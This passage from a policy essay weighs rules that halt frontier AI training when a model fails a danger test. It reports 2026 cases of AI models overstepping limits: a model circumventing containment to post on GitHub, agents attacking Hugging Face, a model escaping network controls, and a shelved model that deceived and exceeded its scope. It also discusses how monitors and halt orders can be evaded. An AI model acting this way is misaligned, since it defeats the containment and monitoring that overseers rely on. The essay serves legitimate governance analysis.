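Moving from the original threshold to the stricter one catches 15 more dangerous runs but also halts 135 more harmless ones, or nine for each extra dangerous run caught. Whether the stricter threshold is better depends on how much harm a wrongful halt does compared with a dangerous model.

Repeating a test also adds false alarms. If each of three independent tests wrongly fails 10% of harmless runs, a harmless run has about a 27% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.9³). To keep the total at 10%, the developer or regulator would have to loosen each test's threshold until it wrongly failed only about 3.5% of harmless runs. Each test would then catch fewer dangerous models, although the three together might still catch more than a single test would.

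The tests wouldn't really be independent, because they would use similar tasks on versions of the same model. If a harmless model fails on day 25 because of a badly designed task, it will probably fail on day 50 for the same reason. The true total would then lie between 10% and 27%.

A better way to reduce false alarms is to follow a failed test with a more careful one. Suppose the second test catches 90% of the dangerous runs sent to it and wrongly fails 10% of the harmless ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Of the 170 runs that failed the first test, it would halt 72 dangerous and 9 harmless ones. Almost 90% of halts would be justified, but the second test would miss 8 dangerous runs that the first had caught.

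Nobody knows the real error rates of these tests. To measure them, researchers would need many models whose danger they already knew, but there are few frontier models and little agreement about which are dangerous. A regulator could get a partial estimate by planting known abilities in smaller models and measuring how often testers find them.

### Would constant testing bring training to a halt?

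Inference Magazine objects that as models improve, testers must check more abilities over longer tasks, until the testing stops the training. It compares this to a jeep crossing a desert, which needs more fuel to go further and still more to carry the added fuel. The magazine also doubts that quick tests would persuade anyone to stop. Its example is a student who built a small nuclear fusion device in 36 hours with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A multiple-choice test could show that a model knows about such devices, but not how much it would speed up a beginner.

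The objection is strong against a rule that stops training for a full assessment at every milestone. If each assessment took 25 days, the three in the invented run would lengthen it from 100 days to 175. Competition for chips would also be a real problem, since the chips that run a hundred copies of a model through a long test can't run other experiments.

A rule can instead let testers work on a copy while training continues, with the developer stopping only when a quick test gives a warning. Even if the developer waits for the results of three one-day quick tests, and the 17% of runs that fail one wait another 25 days for a full assessment, the average delay is about seven days (3 + 0.17 × 25). Inference Magazine was writing about a draft of the European code. The final text, which METR quotes, takes a similar approach. It allows "lighter-touch" evaluations at suitable points and requires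 a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

Quick tests are most convincing for hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack worked, and least convincing for dangers that depend on how much a model helps a person, because no one-day test can replace a trial with people. For those dangers, a developer would have to run the trial on an earlier version of the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A regulator would then be deciding whether to let training continue using results from a version that the developer had already improved.

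## What exactly is halted, and what happens to the partly trained model?

Developers train several versions of a model in parallel, go back to old checkpoints, use one model to produce training data for another, and keep adjusting models after release. It is therefore unclear which of this work an order to halt "the training run" covers, and a developer could obey a narrowly worded order while continuing most of it.

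### Ways around a narrow order

The narrowest rule would cover only pretraining, the focus of early AI laws. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that nearly every major regulation in force or in draft was based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new abilities. Under a pretraining-only rule, a developer whose model failed on day 50 of the hypothetical 100-day run could stop pretraining and start reinforcement learning on the checkpoint the next day.

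A rule that ignores RL would leave out a good deal of training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between pretraining and RL to get the best model. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. Frontier models are far larger, so their best share may be quite different, but the trend doesn't support ignoring RL.

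If the rule does cover RL, it must also specify which RL runs have to stop. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes how its developers used RL to turn one fine-tuned model into separate specialists in mathematics, coding, tool use and other areas. They then trained a single general model to reproduce what the specialists could do. If the coding specialist failed a hacking test, an order to stop only that run would leave the other specialists in training, and the developer could still train the general model to reproduce the coding specialist's skills.

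The developer could get around the halt even more easily by using an old checkpoint. After the failure on day 50, it could load the checkpoint from day 49, change a setting and call the result a new run. The new model would be one day of training away from the ability that caused the halt. If the law counted the days between tests from the start of each run, the developer would not have to test the model for another 25 days.

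A developer could also keep the failed model's weights frozen and train a different model on its answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, gained from worked solutions by three commercial models. On a set of school mathematics problems, the small model scored less than 1% before any training, about 3% after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training with the worked solutions. The worked solutions helped much less on a harder set, where the model scored 11% with final answers alone and 12% to 16% with worked solutions. So a failed model's outputs can pass some of its ability to a new model very cheaply, though probably not the hardest parts.

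The last gap is fine-tuning after release. A rule about models "in development" would stop applying once the developer put an early version on the market, and the developer could then resume training it. The Allen Institute, for example, kept training Olmo 3 after publishing it.

| Gap | What the order would have to add |
|---|---|
| RL after pretraining | Every change to the weights, at any stage |
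| Parallel runs | Other models trained from the same starting weights |
| Old checkpoints | Earlier copies from the failed run |
| The failed model's outputs | Training another model on its answers or its scores |
| Fine-tuning after release | Versions already on the market |

The order would forbid any computation that changes the weights of the failed model or closely related models, or that trains another model on the failed model's outputs, except for repairs the regulator has approved.

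This definition could easily become too broad. If it covered every earlier checkpoint, the developer would have to start over, even though the model passed its test on day 25. A fairer rule would let the developer return to the day-25 checkpoint, provided it changed something relevant and tested more often from then on. Models also write much of the code at frontier companies, so an order covering everything a failed model had contributed to might stop the whole company. It would be more sensible to cover only the training data and scores the model produced, because these directly shape the next model.

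The developer would need good records to comply. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026 recommend that developers be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can remove its influence. A regulator could use such records to find models related to one that failed.

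Even the broad definition leaves a developer free to run the model it already has, and better scaffolding can make that model more capable without any training. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat restrictions on training, post-training and inference (running a model to produce output) as three separate powers. They point out that once a dangerous model exists, restrictions on training matter less and governments have to focus on restricting inference. A halt therefore needs a matching limit on internal use, or the developer could start using the checkpoint immediately.

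### Stopping the computation

Stopping a training run is technically easy, since engineers already stop and restart runs after crashes. It is harder to stop runs quickly across a company and to be sure that nothing is still running.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's 35-second stop system of the same name, which connects to every research job in which a model produces output, including the attempts that models make during RL, evaluations and data processing. If the system goes down, the models' output stops too, so nobody could keep a job going by disabling it.

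A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that the system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. The 35-second delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

People take much longer to use the switch than the switch takes to work. When a model in training got limited internet access in September, OpenAI's monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the case three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. That is more than 250 times as long as Control Room takes. A law that required a fast switch but set no deadline for using it would fix only the smaller part of the delay. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this by having a run pause automatically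 if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

Control Room also couldn't halt all training under a stop-if-fails rule, because it only stops models from producing output. An RL run would soon have nothing to learn from, since it needs a constant supply of new attempts to score. But pretraining would continue, because it uses text that the developer collected beforehand. To halt pretraining, a company needs a second switch in the software that assigns chips to training jobs.

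A regulator would then have to confirm the halt. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis rated how ready various methods were in 2025. "High" means no technological hurdles remain, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means not even working prototypes exist.

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Periodic inspections of data centres | High |
| Controls at the data centre, such as switches that cut off chips | High |
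| Protected channels for whistleblowers | High |
| Auditors working inside the company | Medium |
| Monitoring through software | Low |
| Monitoring mechanisms built into chips | Low |

Barnett and colleagues call these ratings preliminary, and they were considering a halt across many countries, where compliance is much harder to check. The ratings are encouraging for a domestic rule because the methods that are ready are ordinary ones. But it is easier to confirm that a data centre is switched off than to confirm that one job has stopped while the others continue. A company that halts a run will want to use those chips for something else, perhaps serving customers, and the two kinds of work may look similar from outside the building. The best solution is probably an auditor inside the company who can read the list of running jobs. The auditor would also need a complete list of the company's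 clusters, including rented ones, since the developer could copy the checkpoint to another site and continue training there.

### Where to put the checkpoint

When training halts, the model's latest checkpoint remains on the company's disks. Company policies tend to give this little attention. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Meta with a clear commitment to pause development at its critical threshold, but asks for more detail on how Meta would stop the work and contain the model during the pause. Without containment, the risk throughout the pause can stay above the level the company has called unacceptable.

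There are four main options.

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness | Can the run resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict security at the company | Simple, and quick to reverse | The company guards a model it would like to use | Yes |
| Outside custody | The company can't use the model alone | The company may have another copy | Yes, with the custodian's consent |
| Safety research only | People can learn why the model failed | The model is still running | Yes |
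| Deletion | Nothing left to steal, if it is complete | Nobody can verify it | Only from an earlier checkpoint |

Strict security at the company is the least disruptive option. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that in principle a developer should protect a model at every stage from data to post-training, though it expects attackers to target the post-trained weights first. It also notes that many people end up with access to the weights because so many teams contribute to a model. A halt is a good opportunity to restrict that access, because almost nobody needs the weights during a pause. The weakness of this option is that the company has an incentive to break the halt. In the hypothetical case, it has spent $500 million on the checkpoint and its rivals are still working, yet only its own security department keeps its researchers from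 using the model.

Outside custody would remove that temptation. In the simplest version, the company encrypts the checkpoint and a regulator holds the key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a more ambitious version called model locking, in which the chips encrypt the weights during training. Researchers could train and test the model, but it wouldn't run outside an authorised environment unless an oversight body supplied the key. Model locking would prevent the company from ever having an unencrypted copy, which it might already have if it encrypted the file only after the halt.

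Model locking is not yet practical. It depends on special chips, and Barnett and colleagues gave low ratings to both mechanisms built into chips and models that run only on specific hardware. Another approach is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. Olmo 3, which is small by frontier standards, has 32 billion. For now, outside custody means that a regulator holds a key and the company promises that it has no other copy. A custodian that held complete models from several companies would be an extremely attractive target for a foreign intelligence agency, so it is better for the regulator to hold only keys while each company holds its own encrypted file.

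The argument for allowing safety research is that researchers can learn a lot from a failed model. Alaga and Schuett hoped that a pause would let researchers study a real dangerous model. OpenAI did something close to this in August 2026, when it moved safety and alignment work into its more secure environments first while many jobs involving its Astra model stayed paused. But safety research involves running the model and often training it, sometimes with its safeguards removed. The Hugging Face attack took place during a safety evaluation. A company could also describe ordinary product work as alignment research, because both can involve teaching a model to follow instructions better. An exemption would need a cap on computing power, no internet access, complete logs, and a ban on putting the resulting weights into a product.

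Deletion is the most extreme option, and besides losing the company money, it prevents further study of the model. OpenAI's guidelines on serious misalignment call for experiments to find the root cause, such as sampling the model's behaviour again from the same starting point. A company that doesn't know why its first model failed may well train a second one with the same fault.

### Why nobody can verify deletion

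A regulator can watch a company erase a file, but this doesn't show that the company has no other copy. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. The regulator would have to account for every copy that ordinary training had made since the run began.

Tamper-proof logs of each copy would help, but even an accurate log would miss a copy made by extracting the weights through a side-channel attack, which reconstructs secret data from physical traces such as a chip's power use. Barnett points out that the developer itself might do this, and would find it much easier than an outsider would because it owns the machines.

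Cryptography can prove that a developer altered a model correctly, which is weaker than proving that the old weights were deleted. *ZK-APEX* (2025) deals with unlearning, in which a developer alters a model so that it no longer reflects certain data. The method lets the developer prove, without revealing the weights, that the alteration was done correctly and that later answers come from the altered model. It doesn't try to prove deletion, which *ZK-APEX* describes as a challenging problem in its own right that often requires trusted hardware.

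A regulator might therefore do better to check what the company runs than what it has stored. If a developer creates a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett recommends, at a minimum, monitoring the developer's inference and watching for attempts to move the weights. He adds that even this could fail if someone copied the weights before the monitoring began.

A deletion order can still be useful when compliance is hard to prove. An honest company that deletes its copies removes the risk that someone later steals the model from its systems. To deter dishonest companies, a government can make executives sign a statement that the model was deleted, punish them for lying and reward employees who report a hidden copy. Tax authorities rely on similar methods, and keeping a secret copy in a large company would usually involve several people. These methods are much weaker between rival states,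 since neither can prosecute the other's executives. Within one country, deletion is better than sealed storage if the regulator mainly fears theft, because sealing certainly preserves the model, while deletion only might leave a hidden copy. Sealed storage is better if the developer has a realistic chance of repairing the model.

### A remedy that removes only part of the danger

A developer that wants to resume has to show that it has changed something, such as the training data, the training method or the safeguards around the model.

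Changing the training data may remove less of the danger than a regulator would hope, even though it sounds like the most thorough repair. Breaking into a computer probably depends heavily on general skill at programming and reasoning, which the developer wants to keep. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's last model scored 30% on a hacking test and its new one scores 90%. The company retrains the new model without any material on cyberattacks, and the score falls to 80%.

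In this example, the removal takes away only 10 of the 60 percentage points the new model had gained. If the threshold in a stop-if-fails rule were anywhere between 30% and 80%, the model would fail both before and after the removal.

A real repair might achieve more or less than this. Even the invented result is a little better than it first appears, since the share of the test that the model fails doubles from 10% to 20%, and the lost tasks may be important ones. But removing data is harder once training is under way. A checkpoint from day 50 has already learned from the dangerous material, so the developer must go back to a checkpoint from before the model saw it or train the model to forget it. Data removal may work better for dangers that depend on rare knowledge, such as particular steps in making a pathogen, than for hacking.

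When a model has failed a capability evaluation, a more promising route is to leave the ability in place and improve the safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then examined each job separately to decide whether it could resume. This seems a good approach for a regulator, because jobs that were never dangerous don't have to wait for the hardest ones. However, OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored output.

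A halt must last until the required safeguards exist. Fortune (2026) reported that under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will halt development at the critical level until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards good enough for that level. On a literal reading, OpenAI could meet this condition by writing a document that describes the safeguards, without putting them in place.

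### Passing the test again

Passing the test it failed is weaker evidence that a model has been repaired than it seems. A developer that knows the test can train the model on similar tasks until it passes, without changing how it behaves elsewhere. A developer allowed repeated attempts will also sometimes pass by luck. If each retest has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous model, independent of earlier attempts, a developer that changes nothing has a 20% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 49% chance of passing at least once in three (1 − 0.8³). A regulator should therefore use new tasks each time, limit the number of attempts, and count earlier failures as evidence.

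*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a developer's argument that a system is safe enough to deploy for a particular use. That description fits a finished product, but a model in training changes every day, so arguing that it is safe in its current state is not enough. The developer has to argue that its containment and monitoring would hold even if the model became more capable or behaved worse than expected before the next test. In the invented run, a safety case on day 50 would cover the 25 days of training up to the next test, and the developer would have to update it before continuing.

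OpenAI's September guidelines give the most detailed description so far of a safety case for a training run. The Chinese journalist 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the safety case should cover alignment training, containment and real-time monitoring. Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the people running the training have to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

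Under the guidelines, a company should also have a plan ready to pause all affected runs at once if a new problem, such as a newly discovered security flaw, undermines a previously sound safety case. This is a useful addition to a stop-if-fails rule because it can halt training even when the model has passed every test.

The dissenting report and the individual vetoes improve on a single signature, since one doubtful executive can stop a run. But everyone with a veto works for the company and probably gains if the model succeeds. A regulator could keep the structure and give one of the vetoes to an outsider. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In the near term, a regulator who accepted only a complete safety case would impose something close to a permanent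 halt.

Voting rules can also make resuming harder than stopping. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that the project's board might take reversible decisions by simple majority but require a supermajority to resume training after a pause, since resuming could have irreversible consequences.

### How long the pause has to be

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formal test for the length of a pause. In its model, risk is *w* when the pause begins and safety research reduces it at a rate *m*, so after a time *v* it has fallen to *we*⁻ᵐᵛ. Because risk is highest at the start, it stays below a chosen ceiling throughout the pause only if it starts below that ceiling. This is another reason to set the threshold for halting low.

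The pause must also last long enough to keep the risk under the ceiling after training resumes. Suppose that without further safety research, resumed training would push the risk to four times the ceiling, and that the research halves the risk every six months. The developer would then have to wait 12 months. If the research were half as productive, the wait would be two years, so a regulator who doesn't know how productive it will be should plan for the lowest plausible rate. In one case in the paper's scenario, even a 12-month pause is too short if the developer returns to its usual share of safety work once training resumes.

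## What happened when companies promised to stop training?

Several leading AI companies promised to stop training in certain circumstances before any law required them to. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise, while OpenAI, whose promise was narrower, paused some of its most advanced training twice.

### What the promises said

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published shortly before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, asked companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if the safeguards were not in place. Because of the word "or", a company could meet this last request by keeping a model off the market while continuing to train it.

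METR's comparison of company policies found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve, but the wording varies.

| Policy | What sets off the promise | What the company stops |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Training gets ahead of the required safety measures | Training of more powerful models |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | A model reaches a warning threshold before protections are ready | Deployment or development, unless other measures will do |
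| Microsoft, 2025 | A risk the company can't sufficiently reduce | Development and deployment |
| Meta, 2025 | Critical risk | Development |
| G42, 2025 | Security too weak to protect the weights | Further development of the model's capabilities |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A model reaches "Critical" ability | Further development, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

These promises are not quite stop-if-fails rules. Under most of them, a company stops a training run after a dangerous test result only if its safeguards are also inadequate, and the company itself judges whether they are.

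### Anthropic drops its pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, each with its own requirements for security and safeguards. Anthropic said the policy required it to pause training of more powerful models if it scaled faster than it could meet those requirements. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. Anthropic thought the policy would motivate its staff to solve safety problems, because solving them would allow further scaling.

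In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with one that no longer contains the commitment. Its stated reason, given in the new policy, was that if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that stopping training wouldn't have helped anyone.

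Anthropic still says it would delay development if its leaders thought the company was ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. This promise is much harder to trigger than the old one, because a company with close rivals can nearly always doubt that it is ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME he was worried that without clear thresholds, danger might rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

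The argument about competition is serious, but Anthropic could have raised it in 2023, when it made the promise. Its models were then far from the higher thresholds, so the promise constrained it little. By 2026 the promise was much more likely to stop a real training run. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the episode shows the main weakness of a voluntary commitment, which is that the company can cancel it when it is about to become a serious constraint.

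### Does OpenAI's rule demand a halt?

Press accounts of OpenAI's rule differ, and each matches a different part of the company's *Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards in place. Fortune reported that the framework required a halt until OpenAI had "specified" the safeguards.

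In a table of thresholds, OpenAI says it will halt further development at the Critical level of cyberattack ability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It makes the same promise for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that improves itself. The main text of the framework doesn't mention a halt. At the Critical level, it requires only safeguards during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also requires additional safeguards for a model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level.

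Together, these passages require OpenAI to halt development only while it has no written standard for the safeguards. Once it has one, it may continue as long as it judges the safeguards good enough. Axios's report was therefore closer to the rule that applies most of the time, while Fortune's was closer to the only part that requires a halt.

The framework dates from April 2025, when OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the document before it had one. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI was still describing a revised framework as future work. By then it had defined stronger security requirements and started to implement them, and it may count this as specifying a standard. But OpenAI didn't mention the halt clause in any of its three announcements about Astra that summer, so outsiders can't tell whether it thought the clause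 applied.

OpenAI's leaders make the decision. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations, which the leaders can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Under the framework, the group is supposed to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy also makes some allowance for competition, with fewer conditions.

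### The stops of 2026

OpenAI stopped or withheld something six times in 2026, and only some of these were training halts.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Kind of stop | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Staff access to a long-running model | Limit on internal use | Misbehaviour during internal use |
| Late July, for two weeks | RL on the latest models meant for release | Training halt | The Hugging Face attack |
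| Until 28 August | The largest planned RL run | Training halt or delayed start | The attack, and too little evidence of alignment |
| From 7 August | Astra work that didn't meet new security rules | Partial halt to training and internal use | A capability evaluation |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Training halt and limit on internal use | An escape during training |
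| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra's planned launch | Release hold | Alignment evaluations |

The first stop concerned a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had asked it to improve the training of a small language model as part of a public contest, and to post the results only on the company's internal messaging system. The contest's instructions, however, told entrants to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up when the restrictions meant to contain them got in the way, but this one spent about an hour finding a way around them and then posted the results on GitHub.

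OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One came from a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. The leak was harmless, but OpenAI could not have undone it by suspending the model, and the same would be true of a more dangerous leak.

While internal use was suspended, OpenAI wrote new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past sessions with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more misbehaviour. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity, a category that included a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill. That command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI then gave staff limited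 access again. In its account, OpenAI doesn't give the cost of the suspension or say who ordered it.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July and said it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access. It discovered the same day that its agents had been attacking Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI's reassurance covered only one model, but the timing suggests that a company may know little about its other systems.

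### The first pause and the Astra finding

The Hugging Face attack, rather than a failed test, led to OpenAI's first known training halt of the year. This was the two-week pause in RL, which covered some training for Astra. Kahn dates the pause to late July, so it began before the finding about Astra and had ended by the time it was announced on 18 August. The announcement came after the finding, and some coverage conflated the two.

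OpenAI did not say that it had stopped pretraining, and smaller RL runs continued afterwards under stricter controls. During the pause, engineers isolated research systems more strictly, so that a single breach could no longer give a model unauthorised internet access. They also extended monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

The finding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical was closer to the situation a stop-if-fails rule is meant for. In response, OpenAI paused Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluation met the strictest requirements and could continue, but a significant number of other jobs were still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the pause possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over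 cyber concerns.

The company sorted the work on Astra by how well it could contain each part, and let the better-contained part continue while it decided whether the model was Critical, so Astra's training did not halt. This is a reasonable way to handle a model whose main danger is that it might escape or attack something, but it does not address the danger that the model will become more capable in the meantime.

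OpenAI's largest planned RL run, which was for more capable future versions of Astra, remained on hold for longer. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place. Four days later, on 1 September, it announced that the current Astra had crossed the company's highest threshold, Critical. A strict stop-if-fails rule would have kept the run on hold until someone showed that the company could safely handle a model beyond that threshold. OpenAI evidently believed it had shown this, but it did not need outside agreement to restart the run.

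It isn't entirely clear that the company halted this run. In August it called the run "planned", which suggests the run had not begun, but in September it said it had "restarted" a run it had previously paused. A law would have to cover both pausing a run and delaying a new one, or a developer could avoid a halt by calling the next phase a new run.

Astra's release was delayed only briefly. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that its safeguards were sufficient for release. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first, followed by approved defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards might mistakenly interrupt customers' legitimate work, including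 work unrelated to security.

### The second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an internal research model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's network controls, seeking help with a search task. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert, but the automatic shutdown failed and the job kept running for hours until someone stopped it by hand.

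This pause was broader than the one in July. TechSpot reports that it covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, said that all inference for those models had stopped. Either way, the pause limited internal use as well as training. OpenAI's other work continued, and it published its guidelines on safety cases during the pause.

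OpenAI promised to resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system with further simulated attacks. According to 日本時事新聞, engineers added two independent layers of blocks, so that if one failed the other should still hold. Work resumed on 1 October. Frontier training now takes place without internet access, and OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out.

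OpenAI abandoned its training run for the model that escaped and planned a new one with better alignment training. This is the only one of the year's halts known to have ended a run permanently, and probably the clearest case of a company giving up training work because of how a model behaved. OpenAI has not published what the abandoned run cost, but it may have been much less than a flagship model's because this was a research model.

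### A model that stayed in the company

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). She told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). It had trouble staying within its authorised scope and reporting accurately on its own work.

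OpenAI held back only the release. It did not announce that it had deleted the model, banned staff from using it or stopped training it. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or after release, but cancelling a launch protects only people outside. The direct cost was whatever revenue the release would have earned. The gap was short, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

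OpenAI released the first Astra with safeguards after it reached the highest level on a capability evaluation, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly on alignment evaluations. This fits the distinction between capability and alignment failures, because a company can put a filter around a dangerous skill more easily than it can make a deceptive model trustworthy. It also shows that alignment can get worse from one version to the next, since four weeks earlier OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model to date.

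### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, but it has not given a total in dollars. A later summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that the company also described pausing as a competitive disadvantage.

The best figure is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the inference compute that OpenAI monitors. The percentage increase in the company's total compute is smaller. If a developer uses 100 units of compute to run models under monitoring and another 100 on work that needs no monitoring, such as pretraining, monitoring adds 20 units to a total of 200, an increase of 10%. The increase would be higher for a company that does mostly RL, because RL depends on models producing huge numbers of attempts. OpenAI also says the overhead varies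 substantially between jobs.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or roughly 7% of a year, and neither stopped all of the company's work. Because monitoring costs money every day, the safeguards OpenAI adopted to resume may cost it more over several years than the pauses did. This matters for the design of a rule, since a developer that expects to pay for the safeguards anyway loses less from a halt than one would estimate from its idle chips alone.

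### Could companies do this again?

A leading company can halt important training and restart it within weeks. OpenAI did so twice in one summer and autumn, and later released two major models. These cases are evidence against the claim that frontier developers can't stop a training run for technical or commercial reasons.

These cases are much weaker evidence about long halts. The largest RL run was on hold for less than six weeks, if the hold began after OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack. In each case the company could see a way to resume, by closing a gap or moving jobs to more secure systems. Nobody has tested what a company would do if it saw no way to fix the problem and a rival was about to overtake it. Anthropic's change of policy suggests that it, at least, would continue training.

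A stop-if-fails law that relied entirely on scheduled tests would have required neither of the broad pauses, because incidents set off both. The only stop that followed a capability evaluation was the partial one in August, which let some of Astra's training continue. Such a law would work better if it also counted a serious escape or an unauthorised attack as a failure, even when the model had passed every test.

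### Should the company decide?

Leaving the decision to the developer has some advantages. OpenAI announced the Astra finding within a day of reaching it and began restricting work before it was sure the model was Critical. A regulator would probably have taken longer. The company's engineers also knew which jobs were dangerous, so they could stop those and let others continue.

Outsiders learned about most of the stops late. OpenAI disclosed the suspension of the long-running model several weeks after restoring access, and disclosed the July pause after it had ended. It published its report on the September escape five days after it happened. Nobody outside the company could have objected early enough to change the conditions for resuming.

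Those conditions proved too weak at least once. Kahn argues that the September escape shows the steps OpenAI took after the Hugging Face incident were insufficient. OpenAI acknowledged that the escape had exposed a gap in its network controls. The new monitoring did catch the model quickly, an improvement on the summer, when agents attacked another company for days. Still, OpenAI had judged for itself, wrongly, that its systems were secure enough to resume.

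Kahn also questions whether the September report was complete. Transluce, an independent research group, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not replied to requests for comment. An inspector with access to the logs could have settled the question.

Another criticism is that the monitoring that allowed OpenAI to resume training relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what the model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. The reply is sensible, but outsiders have to trust a training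 method they can't inspect.

Companies can also reach different conclusions about similar dangers. Days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic argued in a 186-page risk report that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic later paused some training too, after its own models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic may have been right in August, given the evidence it had. But the public can't tell which company judged the danger better, because each applied its own standard to its own models.

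OpenAI now says it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. A legislator could keep what was useful in 2026, the company's freedom to stop early and selectively, without letting it decide alone when to resume. The developer would have to notify a regulator when it paused, say what had stopped and what was continuing, and get an outsider's agreement before restarting the affected runs. This might have added days or weeks to the eleven-day pause in September, and in August it would have forced OpenAI to explain to someone else why it was safe to start training Astra's successor.

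## Which laws and bills reach training, and which only release?

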